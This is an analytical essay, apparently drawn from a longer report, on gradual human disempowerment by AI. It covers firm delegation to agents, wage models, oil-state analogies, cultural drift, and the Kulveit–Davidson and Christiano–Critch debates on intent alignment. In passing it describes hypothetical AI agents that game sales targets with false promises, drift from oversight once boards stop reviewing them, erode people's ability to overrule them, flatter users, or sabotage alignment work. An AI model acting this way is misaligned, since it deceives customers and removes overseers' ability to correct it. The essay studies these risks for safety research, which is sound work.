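Between 2023 and 2025, a working group at MIT interviewed AI leaders at more than 20 companies, mostly large, established firms in healthcare, retail, finance and manufacturing. Armstrong and Shah (2026), in *Humans in the Loop*, found that many of these companies experimented quickly because they feared newcomers that used AI. An insurer they call Lambda ordered an internal AI platform in April 2023 and wanted it ready by 1 May. A data science leader there had never seen a technology go into use so fast, and thousands of employees were soon using it.

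Firms found it much easier to experiment with AI than to hand work over to it. Lambda's staff proposed more than 300 uses in 2023, and the company put about thirty into operation. After the first year or so, finance chiefs across the sample started asking what the tools earned. Armstrong and Shah found no significant layoffs and no large change in how firms organised work, but they did find that people shifted from carrying out tasks to supervising systems that carry them out. Firms also used the same tools quite differently, and Armstrong and Shah conclude that employers have substantial discretion.

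That conclusion is evidence against any claim that competition dictates a single outcome, but the choice of sample weakens this evidence. In the selection model, established firms that keep people in every decision are growing and healthy in the third year, so an interviewer would find no sign of trouble. Armstrong and Shah recognise this limit and suggest that any transformation may come from new companies organised in a completely different way. They also spoke mostly to managers rather than to the workers affected, and agents came up only near the end of their research.

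The strongest evidence of delegation to agents comes from Anthropic, which builds them and uses them in its own research and engineering. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (2026) that by August, agents directed by employees logged six times as many hours as the employees did. Output per person rose in code, sales and contracts. Reading everything their agents produced would take even non-technical staff half the working week, so employees build tools to monitor the agents instead. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (2026) that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for a person.

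This is the freight manager's problem on a larger scale. Once most of the delay comes from waiting for people, each approval a company drops makes its agents more productive, and a competitor that drops it first gets the benefit. The Anthropic figures show that this pressure exists, but not that people there have lost control of important decisions. Wilmers and colleagues found that hiring managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgment, which suggests that the company still wants people to make some of those decisions.

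Hiring at Anthropic also partly fits the idea of anticipatory disinvestment. 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news account of the company's study, gives the junior share of technical hires as 27% in early 2025 and 9% in 2026. In an internal survey in April, about a third of machine-learning managers said they were hiring fewer people because of AI. But the company tripled in size over the past year, so it may still employ more junior staff than before. It also sells the product whose effects it is measuring. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) reports that researchers speaking to the Guardian questioned the motives and framing of the study, which came out shortly before an expected stock market listing.

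Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, found few layoffs but less hiring. Neely (2026), in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*, reports that two-thirds of the companies were hiring less because of AI, while only two described somebody losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. One company cut the number of document reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90%. Another decided it could do without junior analysts because executives could now use AI to query the company's databases themselves. Neely points out that junior analysts learn what to question in the results by writing and defending those queries. The company has saved some salaries, but it may also have stopped training people who could later tell it when an AI's analysis is wrong.

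These companies had already chosen to buy Claude, so they don't represent business in general. It is also unclear whether AI explains the wider decline in junior hiring. *Closing the AI Hype Gap* (Hamel and Zanini, 2026) cites a study led by Morgan Frank of the University of Pittsburgh, which found that conditions for entry-level jobs exposed to AI began to weaken in early 2022, months before the release of ChatGPT. Nearly half of the 16% decline had happened by June 2023, too early for companies to have automated so many jobs. Frank and his co-authors think rising interest rates and cuts at large technology firms after the pandemic hiring boom are likelier causes. Armstrong and Shah couldn't tell whether hiring of junior software engineers slowed because of what AI tools already did or what employers expected them to do. If expectations were the main cause, the slowdown would still be anticipatory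 disinvestment, and the loss of training would be the same.

### Firms that kept people or brought them back

Some companies have considered full delegation and decided against it. A technology firm in the MIT study uses a language model to sort customer inquiries but has older, rule-based software send the replies, because it can't predict exactly what the model would write. Bristol Myers Squibb, a pharmaceutical company, wants AI to help cut preparation time for a drug approval application from about six months to three or four. The company still needs an expert, because a novice couldn't tell whether the draft was right. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that medical schools should stop training radiologists, but there are more radiologists now than there were then.

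Other companies delegated work to AI and then changed their minds. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In 2025 it started recruiting customer service staff again, and its chief executive told Bloomberg that too much attention to cost had lowered quality. Also in 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced 45 redundancies after introducing a voice bot, then withdrew them within weeks when the union challenged the decision.

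These cases contradict the selection model's assumption that delegation always makes a firm grow faster. For some tasks in 2025 it evidently didn't, and competition then favoured the firms that brought people back. The cases are weaker evidence about the last step of the process, because both companies reversed course early, while it was cheap. Klarna could recruit because plenty of people still knew how to do customer service. The bank's staff had hardly left, so the union still had employees to represent and could object. The cases don't show how a firm would fare if it tried to bring people back after ten years in which nobody had trained for the work.

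### What full automation would do to wages

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh examine what happens to wages if this process runs to completion. They treat work as a collection of small tasks, which technology automates in order from simplest to most complex. In their model, wages depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to the accumulation of capital, meaning machines, buildings and computers. Automation lowers wages by crowding workers into fewer tasks, while more capital raises wages by making the tasks they still do more valuable.

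The result depends mainly on whether there is a limit to how complex tasks can be. If there is no limit, and enough valuable tasks are very complex, people always have work left to do and wages may rise forever. If there is a limit, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse. Korinek and Suh consider versions in which machines take twenty years to reach the limit and versions in which they take five. Wages can fall before every task is automated if automation outpaces the accumulation of capital. A shortage of something nobody can produce more of, such as land or minerals, makes the fall worse. But if AI also automates research, productivity grows faster, which may raise wages along with the returns to everything else.

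Wages collapse because once a machine can do everything a worker can, no employer will pay the worker more than the machine costs. If $5 of computing does a translator's daily work, a translator can earn at most $5 a day, except from customers who insist on a person.

Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) assumes that computers can do all economically valuable work and that the supply of computing keeps growing. Restrepo distinguishes *bottleneck* work, which is essential for growth, from *supplementary* work, which isn't. Under these assumptions, the economy automates all bottleneck work, but people may keep some supplementary work, which could include much of what they enjoy doing. Wages approach the value of the computing needed to replace the worker. Pay doesn't have to fall to almost nothing, because that value might be high if the work is hard to reproduce.

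Labour's share of income approaches zero in this model because computing keeps growing faster than the number of people. Suppose labour receives 60% of output today, and output then grows a hundredfold with the same number of workers. If wages double over that time, workers are twice as rich, but labour's share of output falls to 1.2%.

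## Why states and culture may stop depending on people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that states have looked after their citizens partly because they needed them, and that AI could remove most of those needs without anyone intending to harm the public. If labour's share of output fell to 1.2%, for example, even a 100% tax on wages would raise only 1.2% of output, while governments in rich countries typically spend around 40%. They would have to raise the rest from companies and owners of capital, and a sick, badly schooled or striking workforce would no longer cost the treasury much.

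### What a state needs people for

Taxpayers have bargaining power because the state needs their money. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, cites historians who trace demands for representation in early modern England and France to monarchs' attempts to raise taxes. Groups that have this power can also lose it. According to the political scientist Jill Crystal, whom Ross cites, the discovery of oil made the governments of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to the old merchant class. If a few AI companies came to pay most of a country's tax, they might gain the bargaining power that wage earners used to have.

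Governments also need soldiers and police who will obey. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the parliament building and the coup collapsed within days. Rulers who depend on such people must keep their loyalty, which limits what they can order. With a drone fleet or an automated surveillance network, a government needs the cooperation of only a few operators. It could buy both for ordinary reasons, such as saving money or soldiers' lives, and find afterwards that it had less to fear from its own public.

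Officials can refuse orders too. In 1973, President Nixon told his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned, his deputy also refused, and the third in line carried out the order. The refusals still alerted the country that something was wrong, and the outcry helped to end Nixon's presidency. An AI system that processes dismissals, permits or tax assessments doesn't resign in public. Developers could train it to reject unlawful orders, but the limit on power would then depend on how somebody chose to train the system instead of on the separate consciences of thousands of officials.

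Whether leaders would also lose influence is less clear. Tom Davidson, who has also studied AI-enabled coups, accepts in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that states might neglect citizens whose work they no longer need. But he finds it hard to see how presidents and the heads of AI companies would be disempowered if their AI systems were aligned. There are few of them, and they would have good advice and every reason to coordinate, so the result would be a concentration of power in their hands.

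Kulveit replied in the comments that formal power can outlive real power. Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from collectors who worked for English kings in the thirteenth century. Those kings had a large say in what was collected and could spend it, but today's king has little to do with either. Another commenter objected that kings didn't lose their powers in a quiet drift. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave way after seeing what happened to those who resisted. The objection is a good one, because British history shows that an office can become ceremonial but not that this happens without a fight, though ordinary citizens lose influence on either account.

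### States that live on oil

Some states already get much of their money without taxing their people. Political scientists call them *rentier states*, and most of the well-known ones export oil. Kulveit and colleagues treat them as a precedent for states that get their revenue from AI.

Ross tested whether oil makes countries less democratic, using data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. The outcome was a democracy score from 0 to 10, and the main explanatory variables were fuel and mineral exports as percentages of GDP five years earlier. The model also accounted for income, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), the calendar year and the country's own earlier score. In short form, the result was

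Democracy<sub>*t*</sub> = *a* − 0.0346 × Oil<sub>*t*−5</sub> − 0.0459 × Minerals<sub>*t*−5</sub> + other factors.

A rise of one standard deviation in the oil variable, or 14.1 percentage points of GDP, goes with a drop of 0.49 points (14.1 × 0.0346). A country as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait in 1995 would lose about 1.5 points. Exports of food and other farm products had no such effect. This fits the theory, because farming employs many people and most of its export revenue goes to private sellers.

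Oil did much less damage to democracy in richer countries. In Ross's model, a new field producing $10 billion a year lowers the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if income per person is $800, but by only 0.16 points if it is $8,000. Large discoveries seemed to do no discernible harm in Norway, Britain or the United States.

It was harder to establish why oil-rich states were less democratic. States that relied more on personal and corporate taxes were more democratic, and including taxes in the model shrank the oil effect by 17%. But the tax effect faded when Ross allowed two or three years for it to appear. Oil exporters spent more on their armed forces, though they didn't have more soldiers, and the link between military spending and autocracy was weak. A third possible reason is that oil can make a country rich without moving its people into skilled industrial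 and service jobs, which give workers bargaining power against elites. Most of Ross's measures of such employment were associated with more democracy, but he found little evidence that oil reduced that employment. This third explanation bears directly on AI, which could take those jobs away from people who already have them.

More seriously, Ross reports in a footnote that the oil effect was no longer statistically significant when he compared each country only with itself over time. Oil states may therefore have been less democratic for reasons unrelated to oil. The Gulf monarchies, for instance, are older than their oil industries.

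Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo studied this problem in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They used data going back to 1800 to follow countries before and after they came to rely on oil, gas or minerals, and asked how each would have developed without those resources. They found no association between growing reliance on resources and authoritarianism. In many versions of the analysis, resources were associated with more democracy.

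In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data. They agreed that oil might have done no harm before the 1970s, but found that it had clearly hindered democracy since about 1980. They explain the change by arguing that foreign companies took much of the profit until governments in developing countries gained control of it during the 1970s. If they are right, finding oil matters less than whether the money reaches the state without passing through citizens' hands. The same would presumably hold for AI, so a state whose AI industry pays its taxes abroad would gain little independence from its own people.

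The evidence from oil states may understate the danger from AI. Oil replaces only tax revenue, and even Saudi Arabia needs police, clerks and soldiers, whom AI could also replace. The democracies now adopting AI resemble Norway more than Angola, which is some reassurance because Norway's institutions survived its oil wealth. But Norway has continued to tax and employ its population, so its experience doesn't show how a democracy fares once it no longer needs to.

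Oil states also have human rulers, so they are evidence about power concentration but provide little evidence about whether everyone could lose influence. They do make it plausible that people could be comfortable but powerless, which is close to relative disempowerment. Ross suggests that people in resource-rich countries may enjoy generous schooling and health care while a lack of skilled jobs and a free-spending government weaken their demands for a say in how they are governed.

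### Ideas that no longer need healthy followers

The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, had thousands of members in the nineteenth-century United States and now have a handful. Kulveit and colleagues argue that all culture has depended on living people to pass it on, and the Shakers are an extreme case.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each follower of a belief wins over two people a year. Followers who stay healthy and active for ten years each recruit twenty others, but if the belief ruins them within three months, each recruits half a person on average and the belief disappears. If AI systems write the posts and hold the conversations instead, the belief's spread no longer depends on how long followers last, as long as there are still new people to reach. AI systems might also pass practices to one another with no person involved.

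Davidson calls this a great point but doubts the conclusion, arguing that even if AI supplies most of the culture, people with money will still decide what to consume. Those who fall for exploitative content will visibly do badly and lose status, while others copy the people who are flourishing. People also have strong instincts against dying, however clever the content.

Kulveit answered that economists usually take consumers' preferences as given, whereas culture largely forms them. A supplier with overwhelming cultural power would therefore shape demand too. Kulveit's example was American right-wing discussion on Twitter, where anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan influence what Elon Musk thinks. The people running them often have almost no money, and Musk is more than ten million times richer.

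Davidson replied that people would own the AI systems that produce the content, and that the bad ideas Musk picked up had generally reduced his power. A participant answering for Kulveit pointed out that people already run clickbait farms. The owners of future farms might be shareholders in companies that compete to hold attention by any means.

One commenter was more hopeful, citing the court of Louis XVI. The French aristocracy read Voltaire, who mocked it, because few writers who flattered it were nearly as witty. The commenter argued that AI would end this scarcity of engaging writers. Even if supporters of human influence ran only 1% of the systems producing content, their work might be about as engaging as the rest, and people could choose it because they preferred its message.

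Kulveit is right that what people read and watch partly shapes what they want, and the clickbait example shows that human ownership is a weak safeguard. Davidson's mechanism should still work against harms that people can see in their neighbours, such as addiction. It would be less effective against the belief that handing decisions to AI is always sensible. In a competitive market, people who hold that belief may prosper personally while everyone's influence shrinks, so others would have good reason to copy them. In the same discussion, a co-author of the 2025 paper called this belief, that people should hand over as much power as quickly as possible, the most concerning one.

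### How a loss in one system spreads

That co-author also complained that Davidson had examined the economy in isolation. Companies can spend their gains from automation on media as well as on lobbying, and media affect what voters ask for, so a loss of influence in one system can cause losses in the others. Davidson reasonably asked in return why the three systems, if they reinforce one another and start out working fairly well, wouldn't keep one another that way.

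The answer depends on how strong the links are. Suppose every 1% loss of economic influence costs people *k*% of their political influence, and every 1% loss of political influence costs them *k*% of their economic influence. An initial economic loss of 10% causes a political loss, which causes a further economic loss, and so on until the total economic loss is

10 / (1 − *k*<sup>2</sup>) per cent.

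With *k* at 0.5, the loss grows from 10% to about 13% and stops. With *k* at 0.9, it reaches about 53%. If *k* is 1 or more, it continues until no influence remains. So the existence of feedback doesn't show that all influence will be lost. Both sides in the exchange could accept this arithmetic, but neither estimates anything like *k*.

People can try to use one system to repair another, for instance by having the state redistribute income when wages disappear. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people would then rely on the state for what their work used to provide, at a time when the state needs them less than before.

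Davidson asked why relying on state support instead of wages would make the state more important than it is today, since savings and property already depend on it. The reply was that a worker who loses her savings can live on her wages, while a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. Suppose wages and state support each have an independent 5% chance of failing in a given decade. Someone with both has a 0.25% chance of losing everything, while someone with only state support has a 5% chance, which is twenty times higher. Asking a government to police AI-generated media would similarly make public debate depend more on the government's good behaviour.

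### Whether people would put up with it

Jedlička's main objection, from August 2026, is that scenarios of this kind contain only feedback that increases the risk. In the model above, organised opposition would weaken the links between the systems or win back part of each loss. Leaving out such opposition makes a runaway loss look more likely than it is.

Opposition can also start before the harm does, because people act on what they expect. Jedlička compares this to a bank run, in which customers who believe a sound bank will fail withdraw their money and make it fail. A prediction of harm from AI could instead help prevent that harm, if it alarms enough people. Jedlička calls the point at which such reactions become strong enough to redirect the development or use of AI a *social singularity*. It could come before any technical breakthrough or instead of one.

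Jedlička expects people who lose jobs or autonomy to AI to organise against it, and people whose living depends on AI to defend it. The opponents might be more effective than earlier opponents of machinery because many of them would be skilled professionals. Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be as uniform and global as Kulveit and colleagues suppose, because the European Union's labour protections might soften the shock of job losses and China's government can control deployment directly.

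Opinion surveys support part of this. Jedlička cites several from 2025 and 2026 as evidence that the public is divided over AI's usefulness, including its effect on jobs and whether people can trust it. In the United States, supporters of both main parties have told pollsters that they worry about AI. But disapproval changes nothing until it leads to votes, strikes or refusals, and Gilens and Page found that American majorities often lose when elites disagree with them. Attitudes also differ by region. The polling company Ipsos has generally found more excitement about AI in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America. This fits Jedlička's prediction that countries will diverge, and it means that a country that slows down may face competitors whose public is keen to go ahead.

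Jedlička lists several forms of resistance to AI so far, including hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage models by planting misleading material in their training data, and the American screenwriters' strike of 2023, but concedes that current protests are too small to halt the spread of AI. Earlier resistance to machines had mixed results. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, but Jedlička acknowledges that the direct impact was often short-lived. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking a capital crime.

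Those human soldiers obeyed, but a government with automated forces wouldn't even have to wonder whether its forces would. Jedlička criticises Kulveit and colleagues for assuming that AI-enhanced security would hold off a revolution. That assumption is weak for the next few years, but it becomes more credible the longer displacement goes on. Jedlička allows that events might follow the gradual scenario for a long time until unrest erupts without warning, and that a failed revolt could entrench the existing order for decades. If unrest came that late, the state would no longer need the protesters' taxes, labour or military service.

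Hollywood screenwriters went on strike in 2023, while studios still had nobody else who could write their scripts. After 148 days, they won a contract that bars studios from requiring them to use AI and from treating AI-generated text as source material.

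## What intent alignment fixes and what it leaves

The screenwriters' contract limits what studios may do with AI, however well the AI behaves. Most technical safety research focuses on how the AI behaves, and much of it aims at intent alignment. Fully achieving intent alignment would rule out the scheming AI and Christiano's "bang", since both depend on aims that an operator would reject. It would also help with the "whimper", because the AI would pursue what its operators meant and not just what they measured.

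The freight company would gain less from intent alignment, which makes an AI try to satisfy somebody's wishes but doesn't settle whose wishes those are or what they should be. The company's agents answer to its managers, and the dispatchers whose work they take over have no say. If the managers want above all to keep up with a rival, aligned agents will help them do that.

Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" for economies and states as well as AI systems, so every AI can be aligned with its operator while the economy becomes less aligned with the population. They therefore call methods for aligning AI systems with their designers' intentions "not sufficient".

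They may still underrate what such methods would achieve. An owner whose agents carry out her wishes better than her staff did has gained influence, even if she no longer decides anything herself. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson goes further and says that refusing to hand control to aligned AI could be a grave mistake, because people can be selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. If he is right, whose wishes the outcomes follow matters much more than how many decisions people still make.

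### A growth gap that alignment may widen

Every AI in the selection model is already obedient, so alignment does not close the growth gap between the two kinds of firm. It could widen the gap, because managers hand more work to a system they trust.

In the version of the freight-quote example where mistakes lose customers, the clerk costs $15 a quote and the agent costs $20.10 on average. Half of those mistakes might happen because the agent games its sales target, for instance by promising delivery dates it knows the company can't meet. Intent alignment would then make the agent more honest and remove those mistakes, which would cut its average cost to $10.10 a quote. The agent would now be cheaper than the clerk, who would lose the job.

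If savings of this kind raised the growth of delegating firms from 15% to 17% a year while the others stayed at 5%, the two groups would become equal after ln 9 / ln(1.17/1.05), or about 20 years, instead of 24. If aligned AI turned out slower or more expensive than the alternative, alignment could instead lower that growth. At 13%, the groups would take about 30 years to become equal, but each firm would then have a reason to buy the less aligned product. In the discussion under Davidson's post, one of Kulveit's co-authors said their real objection was that people might know how to align AI and still not do it, because those who accept the loss of performance fall behind their competitors.

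### Where an aligned firm would go wrong

Critch published the production web story on 31 March 2021, and Christiano questioned it closely in the comments. He argued that an aligned company would also automate everything, trade with the other automated companies and produce about as efficiently as they do. He asked where such a company would end up spending resources against its shareholders' interests. In the story, food and oxygen run out while the machines still get their factories and electricity. In his view, an AI chief executive aligned with the shareholders would put the same effort into securing food and oxygen. It would also have explained to the board where things were heading long before supplies ran out.

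Critch replied that the board might have cancelled those meetings. In his scenario, the AI at first reports to the board regularly, and the board corrects it. The meetings make the company sluggish, so the board tells the AI to act without them. The AI warns that its decisions will fit the board's wishes less well, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement, and antitrust law may make agreement harder.

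Christiano would not call this AI aligned. He considered an AI that keeps its owner happy with each decision while drifting away from what she really wants to be a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent. Critch was willing to adopt that usage but preferred to treat alignment as a matter of degree, because an AI that is almost perfectly aligned can still fail over many decisions. If an AI gets 99.99% of its decisions right and its failures are independent, the chance it makes a million decisions without a failure is 0.9999<sup>1,000,000</sup>, which is practically zero.

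Another commenter suggested that the disagreement depends on how much work the meetings take. If a small team can correct the AI in a couple of days, it was only slightly misaligned to begin with, and the board was reckless to stop checking. If correcting it takes a large fraction of the effort spent training it, Christiano's description fits better.

People may also need AI to be more closely aligned as it becomes more capable. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models an AI that bargains with people over resources. In a simplified version, the AI puts weight α on people's benefit *b* and weight 1 − α on its own goal, and leaving people their share reduces what it achieves toward that goal by *c*. The AI agrees only if α*b* ≥ (1 − α)*c*, so α has to be at least *c*/(*b* + *c*). If *c* equals *b*, a weight of 0.5 is enough. If a more capable AI could do 99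 times as much for its goal with the same resources, *c* is 99*b* and the AI needs a weight of 0.99. According to the paper, the required weight keeps rising toward 1 only if the AI's goal can never be satisfied. Otherwise it levels off below 1. An AI that wants only what its owner wants has no such goal of its own, so the result concerns Critch's imperfectly aligned companies more than Christiano's aligned one.

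### How much people lose by spending on themselves

Christiano also doubted that competition is strong enough to displace human purposes. Suppose owners on average reinvest 99% of their income, while one reinvests 95% and spends the rest on living well. He estimated that this owner's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the fraction of income reinvested, the owner's fortune grows 10,000<sup>95/99</sup>-fold, or about 6,900-fold, and the owner's share falls by only about 31%.

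The cautious firms in the selection model do much worse than Christiano's owner because they insist on keeping people in every decision, while the owner delegates as much as anyone and only spends a little more of the proceeds. Competition may therefore put people who want to keep making decisions at a large disadvantage, and those who only want to own and spend at a small one.

A later online discussion of the 2025 paper reached the same point by imagining two competing teams of people and AIs. The people in the first team ask their AI to make the team as powerful as possible. The people in the second ask for the same, but only if they are sure to stay in charge. One participant predicted that the first team would win but its people would lose power. A sceptic replied that the second team should instead ask its AI to make *the people* as powerful as possible. The AI could then compete just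 as hard and still let them decide how to use what it gained. Keeping everyone alive would cost little, since food for all of humanity takes about 1% of world output, though another participant pointed out that living as comfortably as today would cost far more.

Critch agreed that supporting people takes few resources in the long run but thought that the danger comes earlier. He imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values. A subculture that cares only about efficient production grows inside one of them, too gradually to alarm anybody. It makes its host more productive, so the other culture copies it, and the two subcultures then cooperate with each other better than their hosts do. Christiano asked why they would, since an American manufacturer that gave its know-how to Chinese competitors would lose out to one that sold it. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree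 to charge each other less if both gained. He left a fuller answer for another post, and without one this part of the story is hard to believe.

Another commenter gave a more ordinary answer to Christiano's original question. Companies try to raise the value of their shares, which isn't the same as benefiting their shareholders. A shareholder may breathe pollution from the company's factory, or also own shares in a competitor that the company ruins. An AI could therefore serve the company faithfully and still leave its shareholders worse off.

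Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, thought that reasonably effective alignment of each AI with its operator would eliminate most of the risk. He expected aligned AI to warn the leaders of the United States, its allies and China in time, and governments to step in, since these countries already coerce companies and invade other countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. Critch gave a chance of 10% or more that humanity would go extinct this century because competing cultures gradually gave up control, compared with about 3% for a takeover by a single power. By 2024, he gave a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI and go extinct as a result, in a passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote.

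Christiano's argument depends on alignment that holds up when nobody is checking and barely reduces performance, and on owners who ask for the right thing. Critch's depends on alignment that weakens without supervision, boards that knowingly accept this, and a failure to agree on a common limit. Both thought that better alignment and better cooperation would help, and they disagreed mainly about which deserved more researchers. Christiano's argument about the aligned firm is stronger, because it is not plausible that an AI that really pursues what the shareholders want would poison them. But that argument doesn't show that people who aren't shareholders would be safe.

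### Well-behaved parts and a badly behaved whole

In Critch's summary, the production web as a whole could be misaligned with human culture even if each part was aligned well enough with the people who dealt with it. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, claims more generally that alignment "does not compose". Good behaviour by each AI doesn't guarantee good behaviour by a group of them, and a well-behaved group can still do harm once it interacts with markets and governments.

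In the most relevant experiment that Großmann cites, Shen and colleagues (2026) built single agents and multi-agent organisations from models trained to follow Anthropic's written principles for Claude. The organisations met their business goals better than the single agents did, but scored worse on ethics. A firm in a competitive industry would therefore have a commercial reason to choose a multi-agent organisation despite its lower ethics score.

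Großmann concedes that none of the experiments began with agents known to be perfectly aligned. Christiano could reply that small faults in the agents added up. But nobody is likely to build perfectly aligned agents soon, so the finding matters for the agents that firms can buy.

### Misalignment or a few people in charge

Davidson thinks that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or end with power in a few human hands. He thinks all of humanity could lose influence even with alignment solved, but guesses that this is about ten times less likely than either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misalignment. His estimate comes from *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes he wrote after a couple of days with the gradual disempowerment paper.

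It rests mostly on how few people would need to cooperate and how much they could gain. He suggests that even in the worst case, the leaders could sit in a bunker while their AIs competed above ground, and later control whatever those AIs had won.

He also doubts that AI could remain slightly misaligned for long. Millions of AI researchers, thinking more than a hundred times faster than people, would be working on the problem while humans were still losing influence. If they were aligned enough to make progress, each generation would make the next better aligned; otherwise they might sabotage the work, and the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover. Critch was sceptical of such self-correction in 2021, and Davidson acknowledges that alignment might get harder as AI becomes more intelligent.

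Competition could also interrupt the improvement. In the discussion with the two teams, the participant who expected the first team to win described an aligned AI that tells its owner it can build a successor. The successor has only a 90% chance of being aligned, but if it is, the owner will win. The owner agrees. The AI has been honest and done what its owner wanted, but if this happened seven times, the chance that every successor was aligned would be 0.9<sup>7</sup>, or about 48%.

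To test his own view, Davidson wrote the best story he could in which everyone loses influence although alignment is solved. In the story, customers prefer AI that flatters them, and states prefer AI that justifies their competitive moves. Truthful AI embarrasses the companies that make it, so they stop offering it. They end up deceiving themselves as well, and nobody hears a warning they would believe. A minority that wants the truth keeps its wealth but owns less than 1% of the total, and it loses any vote on what to do with the rest. Davidson found the story more convincing than he had expected but still thought it unlikely. AI has to be truthful wherever people can check it, and that truthfulness might well carry over to other subjects. Employees of AI companies would also want honest answers for themselves.

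Each AI in this story could be intent-aligned, since the customers get the flattery they ask for. Whether the story is an exception to Davidson's claim depends on what "aligned" means, as Kulveit pointed out in his reply. He thinks disempowerment can happen without misalignment if an aligned AI is one that does what its developer wants and approves, and handles conflicts among those wants tolerably well. If the word means carrying out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, he agrees with Davidson. Their disagreement is not only about the definition, because Davidson answered that even the weaker kind of alignment would leave him much less worried about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking AI.

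Großmann proposes a useful rule: specify what people want before looking at how things turned out. Otherwise almost any harm can count as unintended, and so as proof of misalignment, which would make Davidson's claim true by definition. By Großmann's rule, the freight company's agents are aligned because they do what the managers asked for at the time, but the managers still lose control of the company.

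The other half of Davidson's claim, about power concentration, has stronger support. According to *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), a fully aligned AI with the power to dominate humanity would give that power to whoever controls it, and probably nobody can be trusted with so much. Better alignment could therefore increase this danger while reducing the danger of AI takeover. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that states seeking more international influence will drive the development of the most powerful AIs. States that don't put power first would probably lose influence to those that do, which could lead to catastrophe even if the AI is aligned.

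Concentrating influence in a few people doesn't help everyone else. The freight company's clerks and customers lose as much influence if it passes to twelve executives as if it passes to nobody. Davidson accepts that such concentration could happen without a coup or even an attempt at one, if the elites let markets, competition and cultural change take their course. Intent alignment would do nothing to prevent it, since the AIs would be serving their owners.

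### Whether an institution's AI serves its head

Kulveit disputes that the executives would keep control. He expects AI systems in an institution to serve the institution itself, and its human head only in name. In his view, the head of a large company or state often serves it more than controls it even now. If a chief executive tried to give away the company's profits, the board, the lawyers and the lenders would intervene. AI that took over all their jobs and did them faithfully would stop the chief executive too.

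Davidson asked what would make a government's AI loyal to the state rather than to the people running it, and why those people wouldn't see this coming and change the AI's goals. Davidson also asked why an AI that did serve the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal purposes, such as protecting its citizens. Kulveit had already considered the alternative, arguing that if the US government's AI answered to the president personally, the country would turn from a republic into a personal dictatorship, which both the state and its citizens would fight.

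That is a fair answer to Davidson's first question. The obvious protection against an AI-assisted coup is to build government AI that no single leader can redirect, but this also makes it harder for leaders to take back control. A legislature could still keep the right to change the AI's goals, and its members would keep their influence as long as they understood the system well enough to use that right.

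Kulveit used the British monarchy as an example of an office that had gradually lost its real power. The commenter who pointed to the executions and revolutions also concluded from them that the true parallel would be AIs seizing some countries by force, after which other countries surrender without a fight. That looks much more like a conventional takeover than a gradual loss.

Another participant attributed the change partly to kings becoming less useful. Medieval lords could have removed their king, but they tolerated him because they needed someone to settle their disputes. That need disappeared as kings gained real power of their own. This supports Kulveit's wider argument, since it suggests that officeholders are more secure while others need what they do. But the king's powers went to Parliament, which consisted of people. The example shows how a ruler can lose power to an institution,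 but Kulveit still has to explain how an institution could escape the control of everyone who works in it, votes for it or owns it.

### Five meanings of "aligned"

Much of the disagreement comes from what an AI might be aligned with. An AI that serves *humanity's considered wishes* would do what people would want if they were well informed and had thought it over. Nobody knows how to specify these wishes, and Großmann adds that AI systems may change people's wishes while trying to satisfy them. If everyday contact with AI made people comfortable with having no say, an AI could satisfy their wishes without giving them one.

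*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that even a single AI with a correctly specified goal of human welfare, and no competitors, could find it rational to erode people's ability to overrule it. Being overruled can interfere with the AI's plans, while removing that ability may barely reduce measured welfare. People could end up healthy and comfortable but unable to change anything. An AI that served people's considered wishes would avoid this only if it counted their wish to stay in charge among them.

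The table assumes that each kind of alignment works as intended and that firms and states still compete.

| What the AI does | Does displacement still go through? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Follows its user | Yes | Users can ask for help in replacing staff and outpacing rivals, and they get it. |
| Follows its developer | Yes, with power likely to concentrate | The developer's wishes come before those of users and the public. |
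| Tells the truth | Yes, unless people act together on what they learn | A board that heeds a warning alone still loses business to one that ignores it. |
| Serves an institution | Yes, perhaps for its leaders too | The AI protects the company's market share or the state's strength, whether or not either still needs people. |
| Serves humanity's considered wishes | In work, probably; in influence, only if people would choose it | The AI would try to keep people able to change course, but it could succeed only if less scrupulous competitors didn't outgrow it. |

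## Power-seeking evaluations and release thresholds

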